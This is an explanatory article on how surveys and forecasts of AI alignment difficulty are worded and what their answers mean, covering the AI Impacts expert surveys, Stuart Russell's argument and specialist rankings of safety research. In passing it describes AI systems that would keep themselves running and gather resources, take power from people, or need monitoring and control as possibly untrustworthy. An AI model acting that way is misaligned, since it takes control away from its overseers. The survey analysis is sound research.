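# What surveys and forecasts about the difficulty of AI alignment measure

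## What "hard" can mean in a question about alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Since 2016, people running surveys, forecasting projects and prediction markets have asked how hard the problem is, how valuable it is to work on, and whether anyone will solve it in time. For the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Of those who answered the question on alignment, 57% called alignment "harder" or "much harder" than other problems in AI (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

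The survey team asked for a ranking, so that result is not a majority forecast of failure. A researcher can rank alignment as the hardest problem in AI and still expect the field to solve it. When the team asked separately for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Those answers don't give the probability that alignment fails either, because the questions leave out every failure from which humanity recovers.

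### What alignment is

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or buy apples for an employer who prefers oranges, and still count as aligned, because the definition covers motives and leaves out knowledge and ability.

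Many writers use "alignment" to mean more than following one operator's wishes, and some questions about it refer to human values in general. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three uses in the research literature. Some researchers want a system's measurable behaviour to match its developers' intentions, so they count a chatbot as misaligned to the extent that it invents facts. Others call a system misaligned if it worsens undesirable trends in society, even when it works as its developers intended. A third group worries that a future, highly capable AI might pursue its own goals and take power from people. Jha and colleagues argue that progress on one of these can set back another. For example, a chatbot that invents fewer facts is more reliable but also more competent, which is unwelcome to anyone who fears competent systems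 with bad goals. The forum essay *The problem with the word alignment* lists six problems that go by the name. Two respondents who both answer "hard" may therefore have rated different problems, even if they mean the same thing by "hard".

### Five meanings of difficulty

**Failure by default** is the sense in which alignment is hard if AI would turn out misaligned without special effort. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a forum post that sorts possible worlds by the techniques that would suffice, puts "alignment by default" at the easy end of its scale, in which even superhuman systems do the commonsense version of what their instructions imply. People can disagree about what counts as special effort. Developers now routinely train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF began as safety research, but it also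 makes the product more useful, so a company with no interest in safety would probably still use it. A respondent who counts RLHF as part of the default will put the risk of failure lower than one who counts it as a special effort, even if they agree about everything the technique does.

**Effort required** refers to how much research, time and money a solution would take. *Ten Levels* defines difficulty as the "degree of complexity and effort required" to guide a system well enough to control the risks. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a similar scale, which his colleague Evan Hubinger uses in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). On this scale, alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, carrying out the Apollo programme, or settling P versus NP, an open question in mathematics. Hubinger thinks the Apollo level is very possible and is somewhat sceptical of the P versus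 NP level.

Even scales designed to measure effort also measure other things. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities into three scenarios: optimistic, where existing techniques largely suffice; intermediate, where a substantial scientific effort is necessary; and pessimistic, where no effort would be enough. But the optimistic scenario also includes a very low chance of catastrophe, so anyone who picks it endorses claims about both effort and risk. It is also unclear whether effort means all the work since the field began or only what remains. If RLHF turned out to be sufficient, little work would remain because earlier researchers had already done theirs.

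**Relative difficulty** is a rank, and it depends on the comparison class, meaning the problems the respondent compares alignment with. A respondent asked about "other problems in AI" might think of recognising faces in photographs or of building a machine that can do any job. Alignment looks hard compared with the first, but perhaps ordinary compared with the second. The comparison class also changes as engineers solve older problems and new ones replace them, so alignment could rank lower in a later survey even if nobody has changed their mind about it.

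**Chance of success** is the probability that people achieve alignment in time, given the effort they will actually make. It depends on budgets, deadlines and competition between companies as well as on the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that people are not on course to solve the difficulties in time and on the first critical try, without claiming that the difficulties would defeat human science given a hundred years and unlimited retries. At the more hopeful end, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

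The **standard of success** is how reliably aligned a system must be, and up to what level of capability, for the problem to count as solved. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats failure as a loss of control, in which AI systems that act against their makers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. To solve the problem, in his sense, people must build superintelligent agents, keep control, and be able to safely use the agents' main capabilities. People could also prevent a loss of control by never building such agents, which he calls avoiding the problem, or by building them but remaining able to use them safely only for limited tasks, which he calls handling it.

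Carlsmith deliberately sets aside stricter standards. One requires methods that stay safe up to the most powerful AI that could ever be built. Another requires that safety measures burden careful developers so little that they can keep pace with reckless ones, and a third requires that the danger never return. His own standard is loose enough that one developer could "solve" alignment shortly before another developer's system causes a catastrophe. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment has no technical endpoint. In his view, AI is only ever aligned enough, for particular people and with some tradeoffs, and institutions have to keep managing it. Someone who agrees with LaCroix could answer "never" to a question about when engineers will solve alignment without being pessimistic.

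### Today's systems or far more capable ones

Under each of these meanings, the answer also depends on which AI systems the question covers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines alignment as ensuring that AI systems do what people want and continue to do so as they become more capable, which covers both present and future systems. Specialists often reach opposite conclusions about the two. Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that most current language models seemed to him "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about later ones. He argues that people can still read what a current model has done and judge whether it was acceptable. Once a model's work is too complex for its overseers to follow, they lose that check and can no longer find faults and train them away in the usual way.

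Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, made a similar point in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), where he described present work as alignment "on easy mode". He argued that aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but that people may not have to do it directly. Instead, they need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, a goal he considers much easier. Leike could thus truthfully give three ratings of difficulty, for current models, for an automated researcher and for a superintelligence, but a survey with only one question about difficulty would record just the one that came to mind.

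### One respondent, several true answers

Suppose an AI researcher thinks that advanced AI would have a 90% chance of being misaligned if everyone ignored alignment. She also thinks that a modest research effort would have a 95% chance of fixing the problem, and she is 95% sure that companies will make the effort, since they want products that do as customers ask.

If a survey-taker asks whether alignment is hard, and she takes this to mean failure by default, she says yes: nine times out of ten it goes wrong when left alone. If she takes it to mean effort required, she says that it is easy. Asked to compare it with other problems in AI, she may call it harder than filtering spam and easier than building a robot that can run a household, so her answer depends on which of them she thinks of first. Her chance of success takes a short calculation. Success can come about because people make the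 effort and it works, or because they make no effort and get lucky:

(0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.10) = 0.9025 + 0.005 ≈ 0.91

She therefore says that people will probably solve alignment. Her answers "hard", "easy" and "probably solved" are all truthful, and she has not changed her mind.

If a recession makes her only 50% sure that companies will do the work, her chance of success falls to about 53%, although alignment has become no harder in any other sense. If the survey-taker instead raises the standard of success by specifying AI far beyond human ability, she may think her modest programme has only a 50% chance of working. With her original confidence in the companies, her answer is then 48%. Somebody comparing the 91% with the 48% could easily report that experts disagree, although the two answers differ only in the standard of success.

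A forecast of success also isn't enough to work out the beliefs behind it. A colleague of hers thinks misalignment is only 10% likely by default, but believes that no amount of research will fix it if it does appear. He puts the chance of success at 90%, close to her 95%, although she thinks the research raises the chance from 10% and he thinks it makes no difference. A policymaker who saw only the two forecasts couldn't tell that one respondent considers safety funding decisive and the other considers it wasted.

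### The formats of the questions

Survey-takers and forecasters have put such questions in five main formats, and each settles some of these ambiguities and leaves others open.

A rating scale, often called a Likert scale, gives all respondents the same ordered set of answers, such as "not much" to "a great deal", but each respondent decides how much each answer covers and on what grounds to choose it. In 2023, AI Impacts asked survey respondents how much concern various AI scenarios deserved, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the replies whether respondents thought a scenario especially disastrous, especially likely, or both. Ratings of difficulty are ambiguous in the same way, but with five possible grounds instead of two.

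A comparative question asks respondents to rank alignment against other problems, but they must decide which problems to include and what "harder" means. The imagined researcher could rank alignment above most problems by how often it fails when neglected, and below most of them by the resources it requires.

Asking for a probability puts answers on a common numerical scale, so they can be averaged and eventually checked, but respondents must still interpret whatever the description of the event leaves unspecified. Numerical answers are also subject to framing effects, in which a question's wording or format changes the answers even though the thing asked about is the same. AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the year by which machines would have a given chance of outperforming humans at every task, and the other half for the chance by a given year. Grace and colleagues report that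 the 50% chance was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

A question about a conditional probability fixes one assumption about the world and leaves the respondent to imagine the rest. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would exist at some point, and then asked how good or bad the long-run result would be. People who doubt that such machines will ever exist can answer without factoring in that doubt, but each respondent must still supply a date, a builder and a level of precaution. A conditional answer also does not show how likely the condition is. The imagined researcher's 90% chance of failure applies only if everyone ignores alignment, which she considers 5% likely, so quoting it as her overall forecast would overstate her estimate of the risk about tenfold.

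Some forecasts are settled by resolution criteria, which are written rules specifying the observable event that will decide the question. The forecaster has to judge how closely that event tracks the thing of interest, and the two can differ widely. For example, a user of Manifold, a prediction market where people trade in play money, opened the market *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, with Anthropic's three scenarios as possible answers. The market settles on the company's first official statement before 2030 expressing roughly more than 80% confidence in one scenario. The user who wrote the rules judges whether a statement qualifies and has promised not to bet.

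At one point, traders put the intermediate scenario at 56%, the optimistic at 11%, the pessimistic at 4%, and "no such statement" at 29%. These are estimates of what Anthropic will announce, so a trader certain that alignment is easy could sensibly have bet on "no such statement" if she expected Anthropic never to commit itself.

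## Large surveys of AI researchers

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 57% of researchers rated alignment as harder than other problems in AI. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Most of the questions are about when machines will outperform people and what will happen afterwards. Three are about alignment, and their wording was almost the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

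### Who answers the survey

The survey team emails people who have recently published at leading venues for AI research, rather than picking experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. Most people who publish at these venues work on machine learning in general rather than on alignment. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the survey's methods, reports that 10.3% of respondents in 2023 described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, which gives one indication of how many specialists took part.

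AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that the first round had 352 respondents. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the team wrote to about 4,271 people for the second round and received 738 responses, a rate of 17%. In 2023 the team wrote to around 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

The team assigns most questions at random to between 5% and 50% of respondents, so that it can cover more topics in a survey that takes about 15 minutes. The people who get a question should resemble everyone who took part, because they are chosen at random. But each percentage is based on fewer answers than the total number of respondents suggests. In 2022, for instance, Grace and colleagues had between 149 and 386 answers to each of their questions on extinction and on runaway technological progress.

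### Russell's argument and the three questions

Respondents who get the alignment questions read a passage of about 170 words by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, before answering. The survey team took the passage from a 2014 online discussion. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the team's paper on the first round, links to Russell's full argument.

Russell writes that the danger of highly advanced AI comes simply from its ability to make high-quality decisions, not from "spooky emergent consciousness". He defines a decision's quality as its expected score on the system's utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. He raises two problems. First, the function might not exactly match human values, which he calls "(at best) very difficult to pin down". Second, any sufficiently capable system will try to keep existing and to acquire resources, because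 both help it complete its task.

At the end of the passage, Russell considers a system that optimises a function of *n* variables, with an objective that depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. He writes that the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, which is bad if people care about one of them. For example, if the objective of a building's heating controller includes the energy bill but not the indoor temperature, the controller will turn the heating off in January to reduce the bill. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

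Respondents then answer three questions:

- **Importance:** "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?"
- **Value:** "How valuable is it to work on this problem today", with the added phrase "compared to other problems in AI".
- **Difficulty:** "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?"

Each question has five possible answers. The text that respondents read does not include the term "alignment problem", which Grace and colleagues use when they report the results. The passage concerns the values of humanity in general, so a respondent who cares only whether an AI system follows its developers' intentions has to decide whether "this problem" covers that too.

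### Results from 2016 to 2023

The 2022 round produced these answers:

| Importance | Share | Value of working on it today | Share | Difficulty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 4% | Much less valuable | 10% | Much easier | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 14% | Less valuable | 30% | Easier | 9% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | 24% | As valuable as other problems | 33% | As hard as other problems | 29% |
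| Yes, a very important problem | 37% | More valuable | 19% | Harder | 31% |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 21% | Much more valuable | 8% | Much harder | 26% |

The next table compares neighbouring rounds. The 2016 figures are approximate.

| Answer | Earlier round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| At least moderately important | two thirds (2016) | 82% (2022) |
| At least as valuable as other problems | one third (2016) | 60% (2022) |
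| Much harder | one in ten (2016) | 26% (2022) |
| Very important | 37% (2022) | 41% (2023) |
| Among the most important problems | 21% (2022) | 13% (2023) |
| Harder | 31% (2022) | 36% (2023) |
| Much harder | 26% (2022) | 21% (2023) |

The largest changes came between 2016 and 2022. In 2016, about two thirds of respondents thought it less valuable to work on Russell's problem than on other problems in AI, and in 2022 only 40% did. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) nevertheless described its results as "broad support" among machine learning researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. That description fit the answers about the problem's importance but somewhat overstated support in the answers about the value of working on it. The change by 2022 was not a reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, after the team had stopped collecting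 responses on August 3.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise in the share answering "much harder" from about 10% to 26%. With only 150 answers in each round, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than nine points, and the observed difference is about 16.

The fall from 26% to 21% between 2022 and 2023 is much weaker evidence of a change. Even with 386 answers in 2022 and 1,389 in 2023 (half of all respondents that year), the margin of error on the difference would be about five points, as large as the fall. The combined share for "harder" and "much harder" was 57% in both years. The drop in "among the most important problems", from 21% to 13%, is harder to attribute to chance. The 2023 survey added four new venues, but Grace and colleagues report that these did not appear to affect opinion much.

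Grace and colleagues write that the 2023 respondents did not generally consider work on the alignment problem more valuable than work on other problems. This matches the 2022 survey, in which 27% of respondents called it more or much more valuable.

### The round of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 responses (10%). After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses.

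Neither Portfolio's article nor the AI Impacts announcement reports answers to the questions about Russell's argument. The team probably asked them, since AI Impacts says it has used almost entirely identical questions every year. But the latest figure for difficulty with a published account is still 57%, from October 2023.

The result closest to alignment in Portfolio's article is a rating of concern. In 2024, 46% of respondents thought that a scenario in which a powerful AI has badly set goals warranted substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 83% thought the same about the spread of false information such as deepfakes. As in 2023, the ratings do not show why respondents were concerned, so they are weak evidence about the difficulty of alignment.

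### Which problem "this problem" is

A researcher could reasonably take the questions to be about any of at least three problems in Russell's passage: specifying human values, preventing capable systems from protecting themselves and gathering resources, and preventing extreme side effects when an objective leaves something out.

The same person could give quite different difficulty ratings to specifying human values, avoiding side effects and preventing power-seeking. Someone thinking of human values will probably answer "much harder", because specifying them raises questions that philosophers have argued about for centuries. Someone thinking of side effects may see an ordinary engineering problem and answer "as hard as other problems". The owner of a heating controller, for example, can add a minimum temperature to its objective, and engineers routinely add such constraints when a system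 goes wrong. But that respondent might instead answer "much harder", because nobody could list every constraint for a system that acts throughout the world. People also disagree about whether power-seeking will happen at all. A respondent who doubts it might call the problem easy because there is little to solve, or might choose "not a real problem" for importance and then have no sensible answer about difficulty.

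Respondents also read a well-known researcher's claim that human values are very difficult to pin down just before they rate how hard the problem is. Some may have accepted the claim, while others may have discounted it as one side of an argument, since the passage includes no reply from a sceptic. The same text came before the questions in every round, so no group rated the difficulty without reading it, and the size and direction of any effect are unknown.

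Russell's wording also sets a high standard of success. He worries that a utility function may not be "perfectly aligned" with human values. A respondent who takes perfection as the goal could call the problem much harder than any other in AI and still be confident that people will build systems aligned well enough to be safe and useful. The question doesn't specify which standard to use.

Of the five meanings of difficulty, the question most naturally refers to relative difficulty, measured by the effort required. Researchers commonly call one problem harder than another when it would take more work or ingenuity to solve. Few would use "harder" to mean that AI systems will turn out misaligned if nobody tries to align them. It is less clear whether respondents also considered the chance of success, because a problem that seems unlikely to be solved in time also feels hard.

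### Harder than which problems

Respondents decide for themselves which problems count as "other problems in AI", and those problems change over time. Suppose a researcher scores problems from 0 to 10 by how much effort they still need, then compares alignment with the average of the other problems that come to mind. She answers "as hard as other problems" if alignment is within one point of the average, "harder" if it is one to three points above, and "much harder" if it is more than three points above. In the invented scores below, alignment always gets an 8.

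| Problem | First survey | Later survey, same list | Later survey, new list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating between languages | 5 | 1 | not on the list |
| Writing computer programs | 6 | 3 | not on the list |
| Holding a conversation | 7 | 2 | not on the list |
| Running a household with a robot | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Managing a project for months without help | not on the list | not on the list | 8 |
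| Learning a new job as quickly as a person | not on the list | not on the list | 9 |
| Average of other problems | 6.5 | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| Alignment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Answer | Harder | Much harder | As hard as other problems |

The researcher's answer can change even if her opinion of alignment does not. If she keeps comparing alignment with the same problems, progress on them lowers their average difficulty and her answer becomes "much harder". If she replaces the problems that engineers have largely solved with current ones, the average rises and her answer becomes "as hard as other problems".

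This could explain some of the rise in "much harder" answers between 2016 and 2022, since machine translation, image recognition and text generation all improved greatly in those years. The 2023 results fit this explanation less well. Grace and colleagues asked in both 2022 and 2023 when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, and the expected dates moved earlier for 21 and later for 11. If respondents had kept a fixed list of problems in mind, alignment should have looked relatively harder in 2023, but the share answering "much harder" fell. The fall may only be noise, or respondents may have updated their lists, or they may have changed their minds about alignment after seeing chatbots that usually follow instructions.

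Surveys from different years also have different respondents. In 2022 the team tried to remove this source of variation by contacting everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or a related one in 2019 and asking them the same questions again. This shows whether individuals changed their answers, but a changed answer might reflect a change in the problems they were comparing alignment with, rather than in their view of alignment. To tell these apart, the team would have to name the problems, for instance by asking whether alignment is harder than building a robot that can run a household.

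### Important and hard, but not more valuable

In 2022, 58% of respondents called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, but 73% did not think it more valuable to work on than other problems. Since the two shares add up to 131%, at least 31% of respondents must have given both answers, assuming that the same people answered the two questions. The two answers are consistent if "important" refers to what is at stake and "valuable" to what a researcher can achieve by working on the problem now. A simple formula shows how these differ:

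value of a year's work = benefit of a solution × increase in the chance of a solution due to that year's work

Suppose solving alignment would be worth 100 units, and a year of one researcher's time raises the chance of a solution by 0.1 percentage points. That year is worth 0.1 units. Suppose also that making AI systems cheaper to run is worth only 5 units, but a year's work raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. That year is worth 0.5 units. The researcher should consider alignment twenty times as important, but work on making systems cheaper to run five times as valuable. She would probably also call alignment harder.

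A researcher might expect her work to add so little because she knows of no promising approach, so another year of effort would mostly produce dead ends. She might also think it is too early, because nobody can yet study the systems that will need aligning and the same year of work would achieve more later. The word "today" in the question makes this reason relevant. Or she might expect others, such as AI companies, to do the work. If companies must align their systems in order to sell them, an extra academic adds little to what they will do anyway.

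Judging by other answers in the survey, the "too early" explanation does not account well for the changes. Between 2016 and 2022 the aggregate forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task barely moved, from 2061 to 2059, while the share of respondents calling alignment at least as valuable as other problems rose from a third to 60%. In 2023 the forecast moved 12 years earlier, to 2047, but respondents still did not generally rate alignment work above other work. The survey did not ask respondents to explain their answers, so its results cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations.

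The formats of the questions also contribute to the gap. Respondents can call any number of problems very important, but the value question asks them to compare alignment with other problems. Someone could call every major problem in AI "very important" and then truthfully answer "as valuable as other problems" for each.

Some researchers use "important" differently. In the forum discussion of *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, the post's author thought it "crazy" not to place alignment among the field's most important problems. A reply cited a maxim that goes back to the mathematician Richard Hamming, that a problem's importance depends on having "a reasonable attack" on it, not on its consequences. On this view, time travel would have enormous consequences but is not an important research problem, because nobody knows how to begin.

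A respondent who follows Hamming could think that misaligned AI is a grave danger and still choose "not an important problem", so her answer would understate how much she thinks is at stake. It is unlikely that most respondents read the question this way. If they had, the importance answers should have resembled the value answers, since both would depend on whether good work is possible now, but in 2022 the two differed widely. Hamming's reading may still explain some of the 18% who said that the argument did not point at a real or important problem. It would also change the meaning of the "very important" answers, because a respondent who chose one of them on this reading would be expressing some confidence that the problem can be solved.

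### Whether society should prioritise safety research

Another question from the same survey, often reported alongside the alignment results, asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". AI Impacts defined "AI safety research" as work primarily aimed at minimising the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, and its examples included research on long-term existential risks, formal verification of AI systems and policy research. In 2016, 49% of respondents chose "more" or "much more". That share rose to 69% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, 72% in 2024. The share choosing "much more" rose from 14% in 2016 to 33% in 2022.

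Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey of machine learning researchers in 2019, and reported the results on safety in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They described AI safety as work on making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". This covers alignment in the ordinary sense, but also a good deal of standard engineering. Respondents rated their familiarity with the field from 0 to 4, where 4 meant that they had worked on it, and on average reported moderate familiarity. They then answered "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?" on a scale from "much less" to "much more". Zhang and colleagues found that 68% wanted it prioritised more, and compared this with 47% in 2016. (AI Impacts' own page gives 49% for that year.)

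Some of the apparent rise from 2016 to 2019 could have come from the difference between the two definitions of safety. The later AI Impacts rounds make this less likely, because they used the 2016 definition and got almost the same result as Zhang and colleagues. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also tested the definition by giving some of the 1,329 people who answered the question an extra example of safety research, on measuring and reducing bias in AI models. The answers did not differ significantly. The growth in support for safety research therefore seems real and fairly insensitive to wording.

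Support for more safety research is not evidence that researchers find alignment hard. Someone could want more of it because the problem is difficult and needs many people, or because it is easy and a small investment would settle it. Someone else could want more research on bias and formal verification but have no interest in Russell's argument. The questions also use different baselines, since one compares safety research with its current priority and the other compares work on Russell's problem with other work in AI. In 2022, 69% wanted safety research to have a higher priority than it had, and 27% thought that work on Russell's problem was more valuable than other work in AI. A researcher can want a higher priority for alignment without rating it above other work if she thinks it is about as valuable but receives too little attention for its value. Zhang and colleagues' question measures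 how the 2019 respondents wanted society to change its priorities, but its definition of safety is too broad to show how difficult they thought alignment was.

### Who does not answer

Critics of the survey have focused on its questions about extinction, and AI Impacts has mostly replied about those questions. The arguments also apply to the alignment questions, though some of the replies apply less well.

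One criticism is that between 83% and 90% of the people who received an invitation did not respond. If researchers who worry about AI are more likely to take part, the results will exaggerate the field's concern. AI Impacts replies that such response rates are normal for large surveys of specialists. It cites a review of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and rates were lower for larger mailing lists, with about 10% expected for lists above 20,000 people. It also describes precautions against this bias. The 2023 invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and the team paid respondents and sent many reminders to attract people with no particular interest in the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

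These last two figures mean that about 91% of the people who started the survey answered the difficulty question. Even if everyone who left early or skipped the question would have chosen "easier", the 57% would fall only to about 52%, which is still a majority. So sceptics abandoning the survey once they saw what it was about can't account for the majority.

People who never started the survey might have answered differently from those who did. AI Impacts' main evidence on this is that respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate of extinction risk, 5%, as the whole group. People who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to join a survey because of it, so the median probably does not depend on worried volunteers. The FAQ gives no such breakdown for the alignment questions, and a percentage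 near the middle of the scale is more sensitive to who responds than a median of rounded probabilities. If researchers who consider alignment harder than other problems were 1.5 times as likely to respond as the rest, a true share of 47% would appear as 57%.

There is no evidence that response rates differed that much between people of different opinions. AI Impacts found that women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia at 84%. The team knows of a few researchers who refused to take part because of their views, and a very small informal poll suggested that such people could make up around 10% of those who did not respond. The finding that far more respondents chose "harder" than "easier" is fairly secure, since a lead of 57% to 14% would remain even with a strong nonresponse bias. Whether a majority of all researchers would choose "harder"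 is less certain.

The sample probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that the survey team expects this for the 2024 round, because those companies now publish less at the venues the team uses to build its list. The companies employ many of the people who have tried to align the most capable models, so the survey probably underrepresents those with the most first-hand experience of the problem.

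### Whether the questions favour one side

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the survey asks about extinction. It connected the survey's concerns to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. It also reported critics' view that speculation about future catastrophes distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

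AI Impacts answers that it tested its questions by having people explain aloud what they thought each one meant as they took the survey. It also asked about several topics in more than one way, and half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. It says the team has little reason to please funders because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. These are good answers about the extinction questions, where different wordings produced medians of 5% or 10%. They are weaker for the alignment questions, which used a single passage that presents the argument for concern and no argument against it.

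Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that included no such passage and asked researchers an open question. Only 3% named existential risk. More common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%), and more than 3% mentioned the control or alignment of future advanced AI. The survey had more than 4,000 respondents, but AI Impacts points out that its response rate was only 4%.

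The two surveys could both be right, even with perfect samples, because they measure different things. The open question measures which problems researchers think of unprompted, while the AI Impacts question measures how they rate a particular problem after reading an argument for it. A researcher who first thinks of deepfakes may still agree, after reading Russell's passage, that the problem he describes is very important and difficult. The 54% who rated it "very important" or higher in 2023 therefore does not show that a majority worry about alignment in their daily work, and few of them might have mentioned it unprompted.

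### Whether authors of AI papers are the right people to ask

Another objection is that publishing machine learning papers does not qualify anyone to predict the future. Grace and colleagues largely accept this. They write that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting, as far as they know, that experts have often made poor predictions about their own subjects, and that large framing effects are a sign that even the averages are unreliable. AI Impacts defends the survey on more modest grounds. It argues that the survey disproves the earlier claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, whether or not the worry is justified. It also argues that policymakers have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision. It recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates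 and a reason for closer study.

The question about difficulty is less exposed to this objection than the questions about dates and extinction, because answering it does not require a forecast. Researchers compare problems whenever they choose a project, and they know the usual obstacles. But their knowledge comes from the problems they have worked on. Someone who has spent ten years on computer vision knows how hard it is, and may know alignment mainly from the 170 words she has just read in the survey.

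## Surveys of safety and alignment specialists

People who work on AI safety have done much more than read Russell's passage about alignment, so their opinions of its difficulty should be better informed. Survey researchers have rarely asked them directly how difficult alignment is. Instead, they have asked how much progress a certain sum of money would buy, whether current research is on track, and whether people could simply switch off a misbehaving AI system. The samples are also small, ranging from 42 to 125 people.

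### What ten million dollars would buy

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 sub-areas, grouped in 20 categories, and asked specialists to score them. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written a key paper on one of the sub-areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they had expertise in and rated only sub-areas within them, so each sub-area received about five ratings on average. Alignment as a whole has no score. Its parts fall under several of the categories, which also include privacy, fairness and computer security.

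For each sub-area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"):

- **Importance:** resolving the sub-area's "core challenges" and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, where severe harm means more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** spending about $10 million more on the sub-area within two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on its underlying challenges.

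O'Brien and colleagues averaged the scores for each statement and multiplied the two averages to get the sub-area's "promise", which can be at most 25. This table gives some of the results, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the abilities of larger models | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
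| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.5 |
| Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.0 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.8 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.1 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.9 |

Respondents considered two long-standing ideas for aligning systems more capable than their overseers important, but doubted that $10 million would achieve much in two years. The first, eliciting latent knowledge, means getting a model to report information it has learned even when people can't check its answer. The second, iterated distillation and amplification, means training each generation of AI with help from weaker systems, which break hard tasks into parts that people can judge.

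The ranking is sensitive to small changes. If one of the four people who rated the tractability of forecasting had scored it two points lower, that sub-area would have dropped from first place to fifth. The order also depends on the arbitrary numbering of the answers. If O'Brien and colleagues had numbered them from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, research on evaluation methods, which ranked fourteenth, would have overtaken research on how language models reason, which ranked twelfth. They advise readers to treat the results as directional.

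### Low tractability and high difficulty

Tractability comes closest to effort required, since both concern resources, but it measures what the next $10 million would add, not the total cost. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a forum essay, puts the cost of the Apollo programme at roughly $200 billion in today's money, 20,000 times as much. Someone who thinks alignment is as hard as Apollo could still agree that $10 million would bring measurable progress, perhaps because nobody has paid for some obvious experiments. The same person could give a low tractability score to a problem that would take only $30 million to solve, if the work would take four years or produce nothing useful until the end.

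Respondents might also doubt that extra money would have much effect for reasons unrelated to the problem itself. AI companies may already be spending heavily on it, or there may be too few people to hire. Access control, which limits who can use a model and what they can do with it, had one of the lowest tractability scores. Security engineers already know a good deal about restricting access to computer systems, but they would have to do this work inside the companies that hold the models. O'Brien and colleagues recommend budgets above $10 million over two to five years for this kind of security.

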